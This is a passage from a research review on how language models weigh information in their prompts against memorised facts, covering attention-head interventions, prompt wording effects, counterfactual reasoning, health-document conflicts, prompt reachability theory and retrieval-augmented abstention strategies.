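Removing any of these four heads made the model more likely to follow the text when the text was a single sentence, but removing two of them made it less likely when the text was a passage. The researchers picked the heads with the largest effects in the first test, so we would expect somewhat weaker effects in the second. That selection wouldn't explain reversals this large, but four heads in one small model are too few to show how common such reversals are.

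Removing several heads together was also unreliable. With a coherent false passage, the model gave the learned answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how this could happen. It has two layers with one head each. The first head marks which word followed an earlier mention, and the second uses that mark to copy the word from the text. The second head also retrieves learned facts. The model gives the learned answer if

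$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the second head attends to the word in the text and to the subject of the learned fact, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it promotes the corresponding answers. If $C_1 = 2$ and the other three are 1, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 2.7, so the model gives the answer from the text.

Without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy, and it retrieves the learned fact instead. But testing one head at a time would make both appear to favour the text, and removing both would also stop the model from retrieving the learned fact. The same head can therefore support both answers, although Gemma may not work in exactly this way.

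To avoid the problem, JuICE first chooses a few attention heads whose effect is consistent across different types of conflict. It runs the model once without changes and records those heads' outputs, then runs the model again and adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs. Because the recordings come from the unchanged run, changing one head doesn't affect the correction for another.

On six kinds of facts, Gemma-2B without JuICE gave the correct answer 78.1% of the time when there was no false text, 11.3% after a false sentence and 0.2% after a coherent false passage. With JuICE, those rates were 79.1%, 75.3% and 73.4%, so the model could still produce most of the facts it knew even after a false passage. A version of JuICE that ran the model only once reached 52.7% in the passage test. The researchers chose the heads using only four examples about capitals, yet the method also worked for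 facts about books, companies and athletes.

The changes in the heads' roles may be compatible with the single direction that Minder and colleagues found. Many heads add to the residual stream, so their total could carry a stable signal even if each head's contribution varies. Measuring the direction in the same model with both short and long false texts would show whether it is more stable than the heads.

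### When the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues looked at when the preference for one answer appears, using the capitals task in 31 models. They used a method known as the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. For layer $\ell$, they computed the gap between the first token of the capital in the prompt and that of the memorised one:

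$$\Delta_\ell = \ln P_\ell(\text{in the prompt}) - \ln P_\ell(\text{memorised})$$

If London has a probability of 0.60 at some layer and Warsaw 0.20, the gap between their log probabilities is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A negative gap favours Warsaw. In every model family, the gap averaged over 500 prompts per condition separated the two answers decisively only in the second half of the network.

This fits the findings for Llama, in which information about the instruction had its effect by layer 16 of 32 and the passage's answer appeared after layer 24. But the logit lens can miss earlier information if the final scoring step can't read its form. The average could also be close to zero in early layers because some prompts already favour one answer and others favour the opposite one. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so their result shows when the preference becomes readable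 but can't show which layers cause it.

### An old meaning can persist behind a correct answer

Text and memory can continue to conflict inside a model even when its answer follows the text. Wang (2026) tested this in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* by giving familiar words new meanings. The design resembles the Stroop test in psychology, in which people find it harder to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour.

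One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The model should answer "forest" rather than the familiar associate "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". For each prompt, the score is

$$S = \ln P(\text{forest}) - \ln P(\text{hospital})$$

and the interference is the average score for the control prompts minus the score for the conflict prompt. In the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B, the score was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". A score of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so an accuracy test would show no effect at all.

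All 11 models tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, showed interference on average. The averages ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, so the old meaning reduced the odds in favour of the new one by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was smallest when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, as in "small means big". For the other kinds of redefinition, it was larger when the model initially preferred the familiar associate more strongly. This last result is a correlation between items, although it remained after Wang controlled for word frequency and several other differences.

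Wang then used activation patching on five of the smaller models, but only for opposites. He took activations from the control prompt and copied them into the conflict prompt at the defined word, its new meaning and the later mention of the defined word. To measure the effect, he compared the difference $M$ between the scores of the new and familiar answers:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}$$

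A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the advantage of the new meaning. The averages ranged from 0.92 to 1.06. These high values are not very surprising, because the prompts differ only at the two mentions of the defined word. In three of the five models, the patch was at layer 2 or 3, which is close to replacing the word in the prompt.

In a second, more informative test, Wang kept the patches at the two mentions of the defined word but took the activation for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. In Gemma-2-2B, the original patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 3.7 points and barely changed the new answer's. The mismatched patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 6.0 points and the new answer's by 8.0. Suppressing the old association is therefore not enough if the intervention also weakens the new answer. Something similar may have made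 both kinds of answers rarer when Yu and colleagues applied their multiplier to CounterFact. However, the activation from the other item usually represented a different word, so it is not surprising that it reduced support for the right one.

### A readable signal may go unused

A signal that a probe can read inside a model may reveal little about how the model behaves. A forum report describes an experiment on the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, which included predictions and matters of opinion. A probe at layer 15 distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each group, so that the larger group doesn't dominate). Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had little to do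 with whether a question had an answer.

The model may represent answerability but not use it when deciding whether to abstain. Alternatively, the probe may have detected differences in wording or subject matter, since the answerable questions came from existing question-answering datasets and the unanswerable ones came from a different source. The abstention rates are also uncertain, because a small language model labelled the replies and a person checked only 15 of them. The experiment didn't test whether changing the signal the probe detected would change how often the model abstains.

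The evidence on context-memory conflicts is stronger, because changing internal values did change the answers. It explains how a model can repeat a false statement from its prompt even though it can still recall the correct fact, but not why some texts override the model's memory and others don't when the prompt doesn't specify which source to use. Researchers could measure the value along Minder and colleagues' direction in ordinary conflicts, without altering it, and check whether it predicts which answer the model gives. They could then use supporting, misleading and irrelevant texts to see whether the value reflects the quality of the evidence or just the presence of an answer to copy. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the weights aren't public.

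## Where does steering by context fail?

Telling a model which source to use made a bigger difference than anything else Jeripity Venkata tried, but his texts were single false sentences. The same kind of instruction worked much less well in *Task Matters*, where Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its learned answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, but only 33.7% of the time if a plausible passage contradicted it.

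### Instructions to use or ignore a passage

The questions came from two published datasets in which each question has at least two conflicting answers, each with its own passage. The researchers asked every model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. For each model, they kept only the questions where it accepted one answer and rejected the other in every wording. One passage supported the model's answer, and another plausibly contradicted it. GPT-4o rewrote the supporting passage into a third, implausible one. For example, if a model accepted that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

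The models had to use these passages in five tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from their own knowledge alone
- combine the passage with their own knowledge
- read two conflicting passages and report both answers

Contradictions had little effect on copying. In the other tasks, all six models did worse when the required answer conflicted with what they had learned, or when they were supposed to give the learned answer but the passage contradicted it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models were told to use only their own knowledge.

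| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

In the first column, the passage states the answer the models are supposed to recall, so those scores don't show what the models can do unaided. The last column is a safer baseline, although a rewritten passage may still contain clues to the original answer. The plausible passage lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 38 points relative to the last column, rather than 55 relative to the first.

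A wrong answer here also doesn't always mean that the model followed the passage. The prompt allowed it to choose more than one option, and choosing both the learned answer and the passage's answer counted as wrong. With partial credit, Qwen2.5-14B's score with plausible contradictions rose from 25.7 to 32.0, which suggests that it chose both about one time in ten. Choosing both might be the best reply in ordinary use, since both answers came from published sources.

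The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also had limits. When Sun and colleagues gave it to GPT-5.2, the model scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with what it had learned. Under a similar instruction, Jeripity Venkata's five models had followed the false sentence in every scored answer. His questions were open-ended, though, while Sun and colleagues listed the learned answer among four options and asked for an explanation before the choice. Both differences could have made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose the learned answer.

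Firmer wording doesn't reliably help. When a plausible passage contradicted what Mistral-7B had learned, the model gave its learned answer 15.3% of the time with a neutral instruction and 23.1% when the prompt said it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use its own knowledge. OLMo2-7B's average score across the tasks fell from 44.5 to 30.8 with the firmer wording. Mistral's results on one task also conflict with the paper's conclusion that the pattern was the same at every strength of wording. When Mistral had to answer from the passage alone under the neutral instruction, it scored 57.5% with plausible contradictions and 44.8% with passages that agreed with what it had learned. In the main experiment the order was reversed, with scores of 28.5% and 65.3%. The result for that model and task is therefore hard to trust, although the other models support the general finding.

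Adding an explanation to the passage made models rely on it more, whether or not they were supposed to. When the passage included an explanation of why its answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 70.2% to 85.5% when it had to use the passage, but dropped from 25.7% to 4.1% when it had to ignore it.

Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version also helped when the task was to use the passage. It is less clear whether repetition did harm when the task was to ignore the passage. According to the abstract it did, but according to the results section, models improved on the first task without being overly distracted on the second. Fouilhé and colleagues found that repetition had a strong effect when the prompt contained no instruction. With one false statement about a capital, the seven Pythia models preferred the false capital between 29% and 96% of the time. When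 the statement appeared twice, they preferred it between 85% and 97% of the time.

When two passages disagreed and both were plausible, the models rarely reported both answers. Four of the small models gave exactly the two correct options in only 0.2% to 1.3% of cases. Their F1 scores were much higher, between 41 and 61 out of 100, because a response with only one of the two correct answers scores 67. GPT-5.2's score of 59.7 could also come mostly from single answers.

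Sun and colleagues also checked whether a model's own knowledge affects how it marks other models' answers. GPT-4o and two people each compared 50 answers with the reference answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. In one case, the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for a toothache, and the reference answer was only that people can treat toothache at home. GPT-4o marked a reply that repeated the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

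That is a sensible objection to the advice, but it doesn't complete the marking task. Still, with 50 answers and three possible marks, three or four extra disagreements would produce the whole difference in kappa. The paper's suggestion that stronger models may be worse judges is speculation, since this test didn't include GPT-5.2.

### The same prompt in a different model

A change to the prompt that makes one model follow the context can make another model ignore it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used false statements about six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. Larger models tended to give more memorised answers for all six, but most of the other effects varied from model to model.

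The wording of the question alone could reverse the result, as with the 95-point change in Qwen3-14B. That model almost never preferred the memorised capital after a plain question, but it did so in 71% of cases after an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", even without "Of course".

This 95-point difference comes from a test of five wordings on all 31 models. The 80-point figure in the abstract probably comes from an earlier test on the Pythia models alone, which measured how often they preferred the capital in the prompt. The GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points, so researchers testing old, small models could easily have missed how much wording matters.

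The models received these prompts as plain text to continue, without the formatting that normally separates a user's message from the reply. This made the comparison between base models and their further-trained versions fairer, because the formatting would have changed the wording. However, people rarely use the further-trained versions this way, so these models might be less sensitive to wording in an ordinary conversation.

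Irrelevant text also had large effects, in both directions. Inserting about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same insertion lowered the rate by 28 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 39 points for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. It raised the rate by 16 points for the base version of Qwen3-4B, so further training had reversed the effect.

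A coherent passage elaborating the false claim had a more predictable effect, raising the share of answers that followed the text in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points. But on Pythia, the paragraph about plant cells sometimes worked as well as the coherent passage. An experiment that adds a persuasive passage therefore needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length, because some of the change may be unrelated to the passage's content.

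The position of the false statement also mattered. When it came directly before the question, after the plant text, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital only 41% of the time. Putting the plant text between the false statement and the question more than doubled the statement's influence, even though this moved the statement further from the question.

Some models responded more to the name in the prompt than to the statement about it. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia still preferred London to the memorised capital in 97% of such cases. In the small models, a denial can evidently have much the same effect as an assertion. For the largest Pythia, adding "not" cut the share from 51% to 9%. Du and colleagues had found that negation changed Pythia's answers, but their scores didn't show in which direction.

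Further training didn't affect all models the same way either. On average, it made the Qwen3 models 13 points less likely to give memorised answers, and the instruction-following Ministral-3 models 21 points more likely. On questions about who wrote a book, the two 8-billion-parameter models moved about 60 points in opposite directions. Ministral-3 models trained to reason gave memorised answers slightly less often than their base versions, but this result is less informative because the test allowed only ten tokens, too few for the reasoning they were trained to do.

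In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were clearly more common for countries that appear often in ordinary text. Fouilhé and colleagues report that this effect disappears in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which might mean that models with more training data store even rare facts firmly. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave memorised answers at most 2.4% of the time in every frequency group, which left almost no room for a difference. Its base version is better evidence, because it gave memorised answers 21% to 32% of the time and still showed no upward trend with country frequency. Repeating the analysis with the wording that gave Qwen3-14B a rate of 71% would be a fairer test.

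### Reasoning from a premise

A model can adopt a statement from its prompt and still fail to infer its consequences. Suppose someone asks, "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a further effect. The assumption could do one of four things:

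| Assumption | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Rain causes flooding, so does rain damage infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, so does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Rain makes deserts expand, so does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks, so does rain cause flooding? | High |

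These results are for GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the assumption was new, but helped only slightly when the assumption contradicted its knowledge.

An accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing, but some of the questions have no clear answer. For example, desert expansion creates more land where cactuses could live, but doesn't necessarily make them grow. The prompt's question, whether one event "logically" causes another, could also reasonably be read as a question about the real world. Asking people the same questions would show how many of the errors are failures of reasoning. Testing each link separately would show whether the model gets the second one right on its own.

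Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, which removes these ambiguities. The models first learned to combine two facts, then trained further on questions with a changed premise. They quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the premise. For the Eiffel Tower question, that gives "Italy", which happens to be right. But if the premise puts Paris in Spain and the question asks which language is spoken there, the shortcut gives "Spain" instead of "Spanish". And if the premise is irrelevant, such as New York being in Canada, the shortcut still puts the Eiffel Tower in Canada. The small models never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, although these made up a third of their further training.

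Mixing the altered premises into the first stage of training instead brought accuracy close to 100% on every kind of question. So a transformer can learn when to apply a premise, at least in a small invented world. But the shortcut doesn't explain the errors of GPT-4o and GPT-5, because those models handled irrelevant assumptions well.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng and Chen, 2026) found that giving a model updated facts can make its answers to multi-step questions worse than giving it none, and that adding more updated facts made them worse still. Some errors came from failing to take in the new facts, and others from faulty reasoning after the model had taken them in. A correct passage that is enough to answer a direct question may therefore not be enough for a question that depends on it indirectly.

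### Correct documents and false ones

Accepting correct information and rejecting false information are separate abilities, so each needs its own rate. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss, and 920 pairs of web documents that gave opposite answers. Experts determined the correct answers from scientific evidence. The documents averaged 2,347 words, much longer than the passages in most conflict experiments.

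The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training.

| Model | No document | Correct document | False document | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
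| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

Correct documents made Llama less accurate. They corrected some of its errors, but on 15.3% of the document pairs they turned a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy also fell as the documents got longer. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, and long web pages may well contain sentences that suggest the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama was wrong unaided, it stayed wrong 66.5% of the time after reading a correct document, compared with 38.3% for Meditron. When Llama was right unaided, a false document made it wrong 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for Meditron. The researchers conclude that the models are more likely to fail by relying too much on what they learned than by trusting misleading text.

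The rates have different denominators, though, and the error counts give the opposite impression. Without a document, Meditron was wrong on about 162 of the 920 pairs and right on 758. It stayed wrong in about 62 cases when given the correct document, while the false document misled it in more than 200. For Llama, the numbers are about 135 and at least 370. If users were equally likely to supply either kind of document, misleading text would cause more of the errors, but the actual balance depends on how often each kind turns up.

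A model could also get a perfect score on one of the two failure rates without any judgement. The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs. A model that always answered "no" would never be misled by a false document, and would beat all eight models when they had only a false document to read. But it would never accept a correction, so the other failure rate would be 100%.

The prompts also complicate the comparison, because they instructed the model to answer from the documents. When a document is false, following that instruction gives the wrong answer, so GPT-4o's 64.5% means it did not follow the instruction about two times in three. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength, while Sun and colleagues would count it as a failure to use the passage. For health advice, we would usually prefer a model that ignores a dangerous document, but then the prompt should ask for the correct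 answer rather than the document's answer.

### Outputs that users can't reach

Even when a model is capable of producing what a user wants, the user may not find a prompt that gets it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), Vafa, Bentley and colleagues separate these two problems. Let $r^*_X$ be the score a user would give the best output imaginable, $r^*_S$ the score of the best output the model can produce, and $r$ the score of the output the user actually gets. Then

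$$r^*_X - r = (r^*_X - r^*_S) + (r^*_S - r)$$

The first term on the right is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. If the three scores are 10, 9 and 6, the user falls 4 points short of the ideal. A more capable model could recover 1 of these points, and better prompts for the current model could recover the other 3.

To measure the second gap alone, the researchers generated a text with a model and asked people to make the same model produce it again, so the target was certainly something the model could write. They used five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone, and 62 participants had five attempts to reproduce the 118 rewritten headlines. Participants saw both the original and the rewritten headline, but their prompts could not include words that appeared only in the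 rewritten one.

Other people rated the results and were very satisfied with only 17% of them. Revising the prompt brought no clear improvement, since the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time.

These results overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a real user could type the missing words. Sampling also affects the results, since even the prompt that produced the target headline might produce a different one next time. Rerunning that prompt and having people rate the new headline would show how much of the gap comes from chance and how much from poor prompts.

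In a larger study of ten image generators, participants' fifth images were closer to the target than their first ones 62% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or any image. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved. Much of the apparent learning to prompt may therefore come from trying several prompts and keeping the best result.

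### What can any prompt do?

A user may fail to steer a model's answer because the right prompt is hard to find or because none exists. Several theoretical papers examine whether such a prompt is possible, but they don't all define "possible" the same way.

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) notes that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is never zero. But nobody can rely on an answer that appears once in a million replies, so the paper calls a model controllable only if some prompt makes it almost certain to express the intended meaning. This requirement is much harder to meet, especially when the user has limited time to find the prompt.

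*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studies the reachable set, the outputs that prompts of a limited length can produce for a given question. Its experiments suggest that an output's initial probability doesn't determine whether a prompt can produce it, so an answer the model hardly ever gives without such a prompt may be easier to reach than a more likely one.

For a single factual question, reaching an answer is usually easy, because "Reply with the word London" will do. It is much harder to find one instruction that works for every question, such as "follow the passage when it is reliable and your own knowledge when it isn't". Let $u$ be the added text, $x$ a question, $y$ the answer we want and $f$ the model's answer at temperature 0. The two requirements are

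$$\text{for every } (x, y) \text{ there is a } u \text{ with } f(u, x) = y$$

$$\text{there is one } u \text{ with } f(u, x) = y \text{ for every } (x, y)$$

A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that the second can be impossible to meet for a one-layer transformer whose weights are fixed. Prompt tuning puts lists of numbers, rather than words, in front of the input and adjusts them to fit a set of examples. The paper constructs two examples that contain the same token but require different outputs at that token. Within an attention head, the tuned prompt contributes to the output at that token in the same direction in both examples, so it can't produce both required outputs if they require changes in incompatible directions. Adding more tuned numbers doesn't remove this limit, but changing the model's weights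 could.

A text prompt also reaches the model as lists of numbers, so any limit that holds for every tuned prompt also holds for every text prompt. However, the proof makes assumptions about the weights and the examples, and it covers only one layer, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32. It shows that such limits exist but doesn't identify which tasks they affect in a current model.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) considers when every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If this is true of each block in a network, it is true of the blocks in sequence. It isn't true for all weights, because an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros. The analysis uses inputs that can vary continuously, whereas a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. So even if some input produces a particular output, it may not correspond to any text a user could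 type.

Another limit comes from what the model saw in training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from its training data and updates them on the text in the prompt. Suppose a model has seen only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. After a prompt $u$ that shows some earlier tosses, it predicts

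$$P(\text{heads} \mid u) = 0.2\,w(u) + 0.8\,\big(1 - w(u)\big)$$

where $w(u)$ is the probability it gives to the first kind of coin. The prompt can change $w(u)$, but it can't move the prediction outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the real coin lands heads 95% of the time, even a long run of heads in the prompt won't produce the right prediction, and only a change to the weights will.

The argument assumes that the model is an ideal Bayesian predictor for its training data, which is only roughly true of a commercial model. Genewein and colleagues support the theory with experiments designed to illustrate it. A commercial model's training data includes many examples of people stating new facts and others using them, so the model can use the result of a recent football match if the prompt states it. Rewording the question can't supply the result, because it adds no information about the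 match.

None of these papers lists the answers that GPT-5.5 or another current model can be made to give. *GenCtrl* (2026) offers a way to estimate that set, with statistical guarantees, from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Because the method doesn't examine the model's internals, it can't explain why the model can't be made to give a particular answer.

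## How should a system combine what the model knows with what it is given?

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses an MMLU-Pro question about the next step in treating an 18-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with a stab wound to the chest. He is in shock, with swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and inaudible heart sounds, and fluids have barely raised his blood pressure. The correct answer is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from around the heart. A tempting wrong answer is thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs.

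What a system should do with a retrieved text depends on what the model knows and what the text contains.

| The model's own answer | Text supports pericardiocentesis | Text doesn't settle it | Text supports thoracentesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly right | Answer and cite the text | Answer, but make clear that the text doesn't support it | Keep the answer and report the disagreement |
| Split, or guessing | Answer from the text | Retrieve more, and abstain if that fails | Retrieve more |
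| Firmly wrong | Correct the answer and report the disagreement | Retrieve more | Retrieve more |

When the system is in use, there is no answer key to check against. Asking the model a hundred times, as KScope does, shows how consistent it is, but not whether it is right. The system therefore cannot tell the top right cell from the bottom left, since in both a firm answer contradicts the text. It should report the disagreement in both cases, which it can do without knowing which side is correct. The bottom right cell is worse, because the model and the text give the same wrong answer, so nothing prompts a further search.

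### Is the text enough to answer from?

A system can at least check whether a text settles the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. By this definition, an article recommending thoracentesis for the stabbed patient is also sufficient.

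To automate the check, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the text and one worked example. The model had to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them using the text, and label the text sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples, though with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. Searching the text for the correct answer was 81% accurate, but a system in use can't do that because it doesn't have the correct answer.

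The researchers then split the replies of several 2024 models by whether the text was sufficient. The table gives percentages for the 115 examples with human labels, of which 63 had sufficient texts and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
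| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

These percentages imply that 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers occurred when the text was insufficient, so better retrieval might have prevented most of them. Half of GPT-4o's 16 wrong answers occurred even though the text was sufficient. The numbers are small, but they show why two systems with similar error rates may need different fixes.

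On three larger sets of questions, the strongest models were right between a third and three fifths of the time even when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models already knew the answers. But some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any text. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others came from mistakes by the models that judged whether the text was sufficient or marked the answers. A text can also supply only the part that a model is missing. For the stabbed patient, a text might explain that blood around the heart muffles its sounds and swells the neck veins, without mentioning any treatment. A model that knows how to treat the condition but hadn't recognised it could then answer correctly.

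Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, they used a cheaper prompt that asked for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. A logistic regression then predicted the risk that each answer was wrong, and the system abstained when that risk was too high.

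Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A system that answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 56 right has a coverage of 70% and a selective accuracy of 80%. On HotpotQA, using the sufficiency label along with the model's confidence raised Gemini's selective accuracy by over 5 points at about 70% coverage, and Gemma's by over 10 points when it answered only its safest questions. The label didn't improve Gemma's selective accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence alone predicted most of its errors.

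A smaller model produced the sufficiency labels for this test. It read long texts in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled a text sufficient if any one chunk was sufficient. This method could miss a sufficient text when the answer depends on facts in two chunks, which may have limited the gains on questions like those in MuSiQue.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MuSiQue, using "I don't know" as the answer to 20% of the training questions, all of which had insufficient texts. The model went from abstaining on 11.8% of questions to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning without any "I don't know" answers had eliminated abstention, so adding them helped a little but didn't make up for the harm from fine-tuning.

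### Choosing what to retrieve

Chen and colleagues use their three classes of knowledge (mastered, confused and missing) to decide what to retrieve when preparing training data, not when answering users. For each training question, they retrieve five Wikipedia passages and turn them into new training examples. Missing knowledge calls for definitions and basic facts, such as what pericardiocentesis is. Confused knowledge calls for clearer sub-questions, such as how breath sounds help to tell a problem around the heart from one around the lungs. For mastered knowledge, the examples add comparisons and related ideas.

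After the model is fine-tuned on these examples, a second stage of training rewards correct answers. It also makes the model more certain when an attempt is right and less certain when it is wrong. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eleven question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Original model with retrieved passages | 37.1 | 37.7 |
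| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuning guided by the classes | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| Guided fine-tuning, then rewards | 43.9 | 49.7 |
| Guided fine-tuning, then rewards and certainty training | 45.0 | 51.4 |

The classes account for little of the improvement. Guided fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.2 and 1.8 points, while the rewards added about 13 to 15. When Chen and colleagues skipped the guided stage for Qwen but kept everything else, accuracy dropped from 45.0% to 42.9%. Leaving out only the guided stage's examples for confused knowledge lowered Qwen's accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for missing knowledge and 0.1 for mastered knowledge.

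The method requires extra computation during training, for which Chen and colleagues used four high-end graphics processors, but the finished model answers without searching. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the original Qwen with retrieved passages scored 43.4%, while the trained model without them scored 28.3%. Retrieval is still the better choice for facts that a small model is unlikely to have stored.

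The classification also relies on the correct answers in the training data. A deployed system could search whenever its answers to a question varied. This would help a model that alternated between two procedures, but a model that always answered thoracentesis would never trigger a search, even if that answer was wrong.

### How far should a system trust the text?

A contradiction from a hospital's reviewed guidelines deserves more weight than one from an anonymous web page. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, build this into the decision through a prior, the probability $\pi$ that an answer found in the text is right before anyone looks at the particular case. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability $q$ then has an expected score of

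$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

so the system should answer only if $q$ is above 0.5. In an emergency department, a wrong answer could cost far more than a missing one. If it cost 9 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.9.

Many systems use one rule for all collections of text, such as always following the passage. The average score of such a rule is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0)$$

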